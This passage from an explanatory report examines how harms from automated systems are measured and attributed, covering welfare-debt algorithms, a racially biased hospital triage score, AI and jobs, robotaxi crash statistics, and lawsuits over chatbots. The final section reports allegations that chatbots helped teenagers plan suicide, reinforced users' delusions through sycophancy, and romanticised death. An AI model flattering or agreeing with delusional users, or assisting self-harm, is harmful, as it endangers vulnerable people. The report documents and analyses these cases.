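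Averaging caused almost all false debts of this kind, but automation made them far more numerous. Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 cases a year. They chose the cases with the strongest signs of overpayment and asked employers for details if necessary. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

In the Dutch case, the model had more influence on which families came under suspicion than on how much they lost, which depended on the law, the officials and the courts. If the tax authority had picked families at random, the model's discrimination would have disappeared, but officials would still have demanded a whole year's benefit from parents with incomplete paperwork. Different families would have been affected, but many would probably have suffered the same losses. The discrimination was a separate harm, because the use of nationality violated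 people's rights even if they kept their benefit.

We cannot put a percentage on the model's share of the harm. The regulator's findings cover how the tax authority processed data, but they do not show how many families came under suspicion because of a high score. A parliamentary inquiry found that algorithms played a key part, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). A later inquiry blamed failures across the executive, legislature and judiciary, according to BTW Media. These conclusions are compatible, and it is accurate to say that the model contributed to the harm.

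### What a public inquiry can establish

By January 2017, Australian newspapers had published many stories about people with obviously wrong debts. The stories showed that the scheme was harming people, but reporters could not see the 2014 legal advice or the drafts of the Cabinet proposal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated that year and concluded that the system was operating lawfully. The royal commission later found that two departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office. An official investigation that depends on the agency's cooperation can therefore be less accurate than press reports.

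The Robodebt Royal Commission had much stronger evidence. It reports that it issued 180 notices to produce documents, received more than 958,000 documents and questioned 115 witnesses. This allowed it to establish what officials knew and when. Its findings also helped victims directly, because the second settlement, unlike the first, took account of the information the commission had uncovered.

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. These findings are not criminal convictions, and the anti-corruption commission did not refer either person for prosecution because key admissions they had made to it are not admissible in a criminal trial.

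Inquiries are also slow and expensive. The royal commission took 11 months and had a budget of about A$30 million, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The commission reported eight years after Robodebt began and more than three years after averaging ended. Setting it up also depended on politics. The government that ran the scheme never set up a royal commission, and its opponents did so only after winning the 2022 election.

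## A US health-care algorithm and harms that no single incident shows

A widely used algorithm in the United States underestimated how ill Black patients were. Hospitals used its scores to decide whom to offer extra care. The patients they passed over heard nothing, unlike the Dutch parents and Robodebt recipients, who knew something was wrong because they received demands for money. The bias became public in 2019, after researchers compared the algorithm's scores for almost 50,000 patients with their medical records.

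### How the algorithm ranked patients

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. These services are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the largest commercial products of this kind. They cite industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

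The researchers obtained the scores of primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The sample included 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, all insured. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme. It also asked doctors to consider enrolling any of their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race. Hospitals treated the predicted cost as a measure of need. The bias came from using cost as the *label*, the quantity that a model learns to predict.

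Cost is a plausible stand-in for need because sicker people generally receive more care. But care for Black patients in the sample cost, on average, $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. An accurate forecast of costs therefore tends to rank a Black patient below an equally sick white patient.

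### Equal scores, unequal illness

Among patients at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

But their costs were almost the same. At the median score, Black patients' later care cost $5,147 and white patients' cost $4,995. Anyone who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups would have concluded that it was fair.

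To estimate how many patients lost out, the researchers simulated a ranking without the gap in illness. They replaced a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the next two candidates were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, 288 would go to Black patients instead of white patients.

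A real algorithm is unlikely to reach 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model can only predict. In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
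|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The change also made the model better at identifying sick patients, although it became worse at identifying those with high costs.

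Doctors had the final say on most enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%.

The study provides strong evidence of what some taxonomies call an allocative harm, an unfair distribution of a resource or opportunity. The researchers did not measure how many people became sicker or died because they missed a place. Some probably did suffer, since these programmes have a reputation for improving patients' health.

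### Why nobody reported it

A Black woman with five chronic conditions might score at the 96th percentile, while a white man with four scores at the 97th and gets a call from a nurse offering him a place in the programme. The woman wouldn't know either score, and she might never have heard of the programme.

The bias is visible only in averages over many patients. Even if she saw both medical records, they would be weak evidence of it, because two equally sick people can have different costs for ordinary reasons, such as one living further from a clinic. Her score may also have predicted her own costs correctly.

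Her doctor would have had little reason to suspect anything either, because most patients do not qualify automatically. A journalist would have had no arrest or false debt to write about, and no victim to interview. The AI Incident Database has a news report on the algorithm, but the report covers the study and the reaction to it. Without the study, the database would probably have no record of the case.

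It is also hard to identify exactly who was harmed. The hospital could re-rank its past patients and list those who would have qualified, but a model that predicts avoidable costs would produce a different list from one that predicts chronic conditions.

### Auditing from outside and inside

An *audit* is a systematic test of a system for errors or bias. Companies usually keep their algorithms secret, so most independent auditors have to work from outside, comparing the results that different people get. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, describe how such an audit of online medical advice could work. The auditor would submit two patient profiles that differ only in name, one common among Chinese Americans and the other among African Americans, and compare the recommended treatments. They warn that such tests can underestimate discrimination.

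The hospital algorithm would have passed a test like this because it did not use race, so two patients with identical insurance claims would have received identical scores. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and later health records for the same patients, a level of access few outside researchers get.

Auditors can also look for bias in data before anyone trains a model for use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study of health-care datasets, tested AEquity, a tool based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. The researchers sampled 1,024 patients, with equal numbers of Black and white patients, from 3% of the available data in a set of insurance claims. They labelled each patient by total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, then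 compared AEquity's results by race for each label.

They report that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased label. If so, a hospital could run the check cheaply before it buys or builds a model. But the 2019 study had already shown that cost was a biased label, so this test had a known answer. The test also examined a dataset rather than a product in use, and it can't show how many hospitals still rely on biased scores.

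### What the developer and regulators did

The algorithm was Impact Pro, from Optum, a part of the insurance company UnitedHealth Group. When the researchers contacted the developer after finishing their analysis, it repeated the work on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess to 7,758:

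1 − 7,758/48,772 ≈ 0.84

The 84% reduction comes from a test. When the paper was published, the researchers were still working unpaid with the developer and hoped to include the improvements in a later version.

New York's financial and health departments sent UnitedHealth a letter on 25 October 2019 telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. The letter called the results "unlawful in New York" whether or not they were intentional, FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

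In July 2024 the financial department issued broader guidance that insurers should not use AI or outside consumer data until they have checked for unfair discrimination, and must look for a less biased alternative if a system disadvantages a demographic group, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. The guidance also makes insurers responsible for tools they buy from others. But it concerns decisions about whom to insure and at what price, so it may not cover software that selects patients for extra care.

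### Jobs lost and jobs never advertised

Researchers could trace the health-care algorithm's bias to one product, Impact Pro. A *diffuse harm* is spread so thinly over many people or events that no single incident shows it, and it may come from thousands of products at once. The severity scale in the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* deliberately excludes such harms because it rates one incident at a time. The tracker gives labour displacement as an example.

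The most direct estimate of AI's effect on US employment comes from the bank Goldman Sachs. In Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost and Those It May Disrupt*, its economists estimate that AI reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. They estimated separately how many jobs disappear when AI replaces workers and how many appear when it makes workers more productive. AlgeriaTech's *The Math Behind 16,000 Monthly Job Losses* gives the two parts, from April 2026:

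25,000 − 9,000 = 16,000

A later Goldman estimate, which the Miami Herald reports, is 10,000 to 15,000 a month.

Goldman itself raises the main doubt about the 16,000 figure, which does not fully count jobs in data-centre construction or jobs that exist because AI has raised incomes. The true net loss is therefore probably smaller, and construction alone could make a large difference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares 208,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI with 319,000 new jobs building data centres. A net figure can still hide harm, because a new job for an electrician does not compensate a graphic designer who has lost hers.

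Employers' own explanations for job cuts are easier to count but less reliable. US employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, according to the *Challenger Report*, an outplacement firm's monthly count (Blumenfeld, 2026). They attributed 142,393 of these, or 21%, to AI (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). Cuts attributed to AI were 160% higher than a year earlier, although total announced cuts fell by 41%. An employer can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and the count leaves out vacancies that employers never advertise.

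Those missing vacancies may be the larger effect. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs.

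In a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found a similar pattern. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, because people who lose or leave jobs there take longer to find new ones. Graduates who get no offers, like the patients whom Impact Pro scored too low, cannot tell whether AI is the reason.

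Whether AI caused the 19% gap is much less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found AI adoption was not the main reason for a similar decline in Denmark. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

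Studies that find no effect on employment are not conclusive either. US workers report that generative AI saves them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their working hours, or roughly 0.36 hours for each hour they spend using it. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) calculates that if employers turned all of this saved time into job cuts, the employment response would be 0.36 on the paper's scale. When Meng and Chen re-estimated one study that had found no clear decline, the data were compatible with a response of up to 0.39, so the study could not rule out that employers had converted every saved hour into lost jobs. This calculation assumes, among other things, that employment responds to AI use in the same way in every occupation.

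The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict, according to research that Irwin and Brown (2026) describe in *1m+ missing jobs*. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall, so the figure is not a count of jobs lost to AI. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody has reliably separated its effect from these other causes.

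### Worse information and environmental costs

AI can also make information less reliable by adding errors that readers believe and other writers copy. The MIT AI Incident Tracker has an "epistemic harm" category, but it too applies to single incidents, such as one false story. Counting AI-written pages would not measure the wider harm, because some replace pages that were already wrong.

Suppose people looking for medical advice mostly read the same 100 web pages, 10 of which contain a serious error. Publishers then replace 30 of the pages with AI-written ones. Three of the replaced pages had serious errors, and five of the new ones do. Although AI wrote five faulty pages, the total rises only from 10 to 12. To estimate the harm, a researcher would also need to know how many readers believed the errors and what they did as a result.

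Environmental costs are easier to calculate, because electricity is measurable, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. Imagine a data centre that uses 100 million kilowatt-hours a year, 40% of it for AI, on a grid that emits an average of 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. AI's share of the emissions is

100,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 16,000,000 kg

or 16,000 tonnes. If the extra demand keeps an old coal plant open that emits 1 kg per kilowatt-hour, the figure is 40,000 tonnes. If the operator pays for a new wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built, and it covers the demand hour by hour, the figure could be close to zero. An outsider may also have to guess the 40%, unless the operator publishes how much of its electricity goes to AI. People who live beside the coal plant could report its smoke as a local harm, but nobody could report the data centre's small contribution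 to a heatwave.

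## Crashes of automated vehicles

A car crash usually leaves an injured person, a damaged vehicle or a police report, so it is much easier to count than a diffuse harm such as a job that was never advertised. Companies also know how far their automated vehicles have driven, so the vehicles can be compared with human drivers. The largest driverless fleet does better than human drivers on injuries, but deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison.

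### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if it made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, described what went wrong in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

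The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 45 mph the car would cover about 113 metres in that time, far more than it needed to stop. But the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that it first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times, and that its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software finally determined that a collision was imminent, Uber's design prevented emergency braking and left the response to the operator. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

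The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with the company's failure to deal with *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

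The NTSB doesn't assign blame, so its finding of "probable cause" does not mean that the operator was mostly responsible. Her inattention was a predictable result of asking one person to watch a car drive itself, and Uber had removed the safeguards that might have compensated for it. Prosecutors nevertheless charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### What Cruise left out

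In October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

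Cruise told journalists about the other driver and the first impact but not about the dragging, which it also omitted from its first written reports to the federal road-safety regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty. It later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

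Cruise's omission of the dragging matters for attribution because the dragging was the part of the harm that came most clearly from the software. A human driver caused the first collision, and even a good driver in the Cruise car's position might have hit the woman.

### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Engineers classify automation by levels defined by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, or *driver assistance*, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must watch the road and be ready to take over. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within a limited area or set of conditions, and must stop safely by itself if something fails. Driverless robotaxis, such as those of Alphabet's Waymo, are Level 4. Uber's car in Tempe was a prototype of a driverless system that still relied on a human.

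News reports often call both driver-assistance and driverless cars "self-driving". In October 2026 a Tesla, reportedly using the company's "Full Self-Driving" mode, killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a motorway in Vallejo, California (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). Tesla had settled a lawsuit over the 2023 death of another pedestrian, in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). Both cases involved driver assistance, so they are not evidence for or against driverless cars. Like the Tempe crash, they raise the question of how much the human and the software each contributed.

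### Robotaxi incidents in 2026

Waymo vehicles were involved in two crashes in 2026 that they did not start. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in August a car in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an unoccupied Waymo, and he died. *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (The Machine Record) describes a November crash in Phoenix, in which a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into a second Waymo. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries.

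The software's driving matters more in a crash near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road from between two stopped vehicles. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo said that its car had slowed to under 6 mph and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report noted that this was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video. A careful driver might already have been driving slower than 17 mph beside a line of cars dropping off children.

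Some worrying events involved no collision. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. In November 2026, the federal regulator began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the update was in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

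California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo said the construction site incident involved no collision or injuries. The company has also paused freeway driving in its other markets. Atherton also lists a Waymo that reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and one that floodwater swept off a road in San Antonio.

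### The duty to report crashes

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers and operators of driverless and Level 2 vehicles to report crashes under its *Standing General Order*. The order covers a crash if the automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

Companies must report a crash within five days if somebody dies or goes to hospital, if it involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag inflates. The deadline was one day until an amendment took effect in June 2025. Operators of driverless vehicles must also report less serious crashes each month. The amendment exempted crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage from these monthly reports, and it ended the requirement to report a Level 2 crash solely because a vehicle needed towing.

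The order produces far more complete records than news reports could. Companies reported 927 crashes of automated vehicles in 12 months, according to a California State Assembly paper. Judging safety from that figure also requires the number of miles driven, which the crash reports do not contain. Many of the crashes are also trivial. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with other vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

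A crash report does not imply that the automated car did anything wrong. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a crash in Miami Beach in July 2026, in which a passenger car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo. Waymo had to report the crash because the cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. The published account leaves out the day and the street names, which makes it harder for outsiders to check.

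The reports give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt. They also omit near misses and traffic violations, so the incidents involving the Austin school bus and the construction zone on Highway 101 would not appear in them. For Level 2 cars, a manufacturer may never hear about a crash unless the car transmits data, so a company with better monitoring can seem to have more dangerous cars. Finally, the order depends on companies reporting truthfully, and Cruise did not do so.

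### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their number of crashes with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

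| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 9 | 65 | −86% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in serious crashes, even though Waymo's count of three is small. The 95% confidence interval for that count extends to about nine, which would still be roughly 85% below the human figure. Waymo's advantage is smaller in rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169.

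Waymo produced the comparison itself, which is the main reason for caution. Its methods come from peer-reviewed papers, mostly by its own staff, and it publishes the mileage and crash identifiers so that others can repeat the work. Hawkins reported that some safety advocates called the data incomplete when the total was 170 million miles. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison can't show whether the DMV was right to ban Waymo from them.

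The benchmark also involves choices. Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of those with injuries. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, so its advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%:

1 − 0.67/2.56 ≈ 0.74

Location has a larger effect. The benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are 0.67 and 0.56. Much of the overall advantage therefore comes from San Francisco, although Waymo did better than the benchmark in all five areas. Waymo cannot adjust the comparison for the time of day, and its cars sometimes drive with nobody inside who could be hurt. Empty cars are unlikely to explain much of the advantage, because the reduction in airbag deployments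 is just as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis. The robotaxis' rate of bodily injury claims was 92% lower than that of all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than that of human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. No comparably complete data exist for sober, attentive drivers, who presumably crash less often than average.

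### How many miles without a death

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. A short calculation gives the distance needed. If a fleet were exactly as deadly as human drivers, with *r* deaths per mile, the probability that it would drive *m* miles without a death would be

e^(−rm)

To be 95% confident that the fleet is safer, this probability must be no more than 5%. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives *rm* = ln 20, which is about 3, so the fleet needs about 3/*r* miles without a death. The US rate in 2025 was about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's estimates:

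3 ÷ (1.1/100,000,000) ≈ 273,000,000

Waymo has driven almost exactly this distance, but with at least one death. A multi-car crash in San Francisco in January 2025 was the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, according to NBC Bay Area. A fleet with one death needs about 430 million miles to pass the same test, and a fleet with two needs about 570 million. A company could count only the deaths its software caused, but it would then need a human benchmark that also excluded drivers who were not at fault.

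The national rate is a rough benchmark. It includes rural roads, which are deadlier per mile than city streets, so a robotaxi fleet should have to beat a lower rate, which would take more miles to demonstrate. However, a crash between two cars that kills one person adds one death to the national total but appears in the record of both vehicles. A benchmark based on vehicles involved in fatal crashes would therefore be higher and take fewer miles to test against. The software also changes over time, so the record of older versions is only indirect evidence about the current one.

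### Deaths caused and deaths prevented

A fleet can kill people and still reduce the total number of deaths. Suppose robotaxis take over 10 billion miles of driving a year, on which human drivers would have killed 110 people, and the robotaxis have half the human death rate. They kill 55 people. Perhaps ten of these die because of software errors that no human would have made, and the other 45 would have died anyway. The fleet has then saved 65 people and killed ten who would otherwise have lived:

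65 − 10 = 55

An incident database could list the 55 deaths but not the 65 people saved, as with the hospital's triage model. A list of fatal crashes is therefore not enough to determine whether robotaxis make roads safer.

The benefit also depends on what the robotaxis replace. If cheap rides doubled the distance driven to 20 billion miles, deaths would return to 110. Waymo argues that driving would have to increase by more than 80% before its service caused a net rise in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. That threshold varies with the journeys replaced. If a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile replaced only car journeys, it would have to drive more than five times the original distance to cancel the reduction. Rides that replace train journeys could add crashes from the first mile.

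Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying automated cars when they are only slightly safer than humans would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it does not justify leaving a known fault in place. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so one error around school buses can recur in thousands of vehicles, and it could go unnoticed if the average crash rate is low. Regulators can restrict the dangerous behaviour without giving up the benefits elsewhere. In November, California ordered Waymo off the freeways but let it stay on city streets, where the evidence in its favour is strongest.

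## Chatbots, suicide and delusions

Families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over suicides, and other plaintiffs say that chatbots reinforced their delusions. Judges have let some of these suits proceed and companies have settled others, but neither outcome is a finding that a chatbot caused a death. Chat logs preserve every word a chatbot wrote to a user, but investigators cannot tell from them what the user would have done without those words.

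### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service on which users chat with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. According to Fortune (2026), the case concerned sexualised conversations between Setzer and a bot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia alleged that his relationship with the bot led to his death.

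In the last exchange quoted in the complaint, the character asked the boy to come home to it. Those words are ordinary in a love story, but they could mean something different to a child thinking about death. Earlier, when he mentioned suicide directly, the character had told him not to hurt himself.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, but in May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, said the judge also kept the company's two founders as defendants and found the allegations against Google sufficient. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would support a lawsuit, so the ruling did not establish what happened.

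In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit. Google was a defendant because it had hired the founders in 2024 (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The companies also settled suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Because of the settlement, a court will probably never decide what part the chatbot played in Setzer's death.

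### Adam Raine and the San Francisco cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from letting his family see how unwell he was. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened.

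OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it said that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use. These claims do not necessarily contradict the parents' account, since a long log can contain many referrals to a helpline as well as some dangerous replies. OpenAI has acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards can break down in long conversations and that its filters sometimes underestimate how serious a message is.

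Raine's case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, which grew from 12 lawsuits in February 2026 to 33 by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Not all of the original 12 were wrongful death suits, although MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes them that way. The plaintiffs' motion discussed eight of them, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

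The families and OpenAI disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which requires them to prove a defect but not carelessness. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the Raines' argument that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI says it provides a service, in which case the families would have to prove negligence. They must prove causation under either theory.

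One of the newest cases is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026) that conversations with ChatGPT had convinced the boy that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers and continued the conversation after he asked whether he should kill himself. If the allegations are accurate, serious failures persisted after the improvements OpenAI announced in October 2025.

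Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly accuse the company of telling the public its products were safe when they were not. A court could perhaps rule on that accusation without determining why any particular person died.

### Allegations about delusions

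Some plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT agreed with false beliefs until they became delusions. This harm could plausibly result from *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. A sycophantic chatbot might elaborate for hours on claims that a friend would probably dispute, such as claims about secret messages or a world-changing discovery.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). In a procedural ruling, a federal judge allowed a second suit over the deaths to run alongside the one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

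Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 11 records about chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar dangers, according to Atherton. In one, the older ChatGPT model GPT-4o "allegedly reinforced" a California man's delusions before he attempted suicide.

### OpenAI's figures

The most detailed company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by December 2025, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, so the first percentage would correspond to

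850,000,000 × 0.0015 ≈ 1,300,000 people a week

OpenAI also tested how often its models' replies failed to meet its own guidelines. An automated grader scored two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and on similar sets for two other problems. Clinicians separately compared the newer version with GPT-4o. The percentages of undesired replies below are 100 minus OpenAI's compliance scores.

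| Subject of the conversation | Undesired replies, GPT-5 of August 2025 | Undesired replies, GPT-5 of October 2025 | October GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 52% fewer undesired replies |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% | 8% | 39% fewer |
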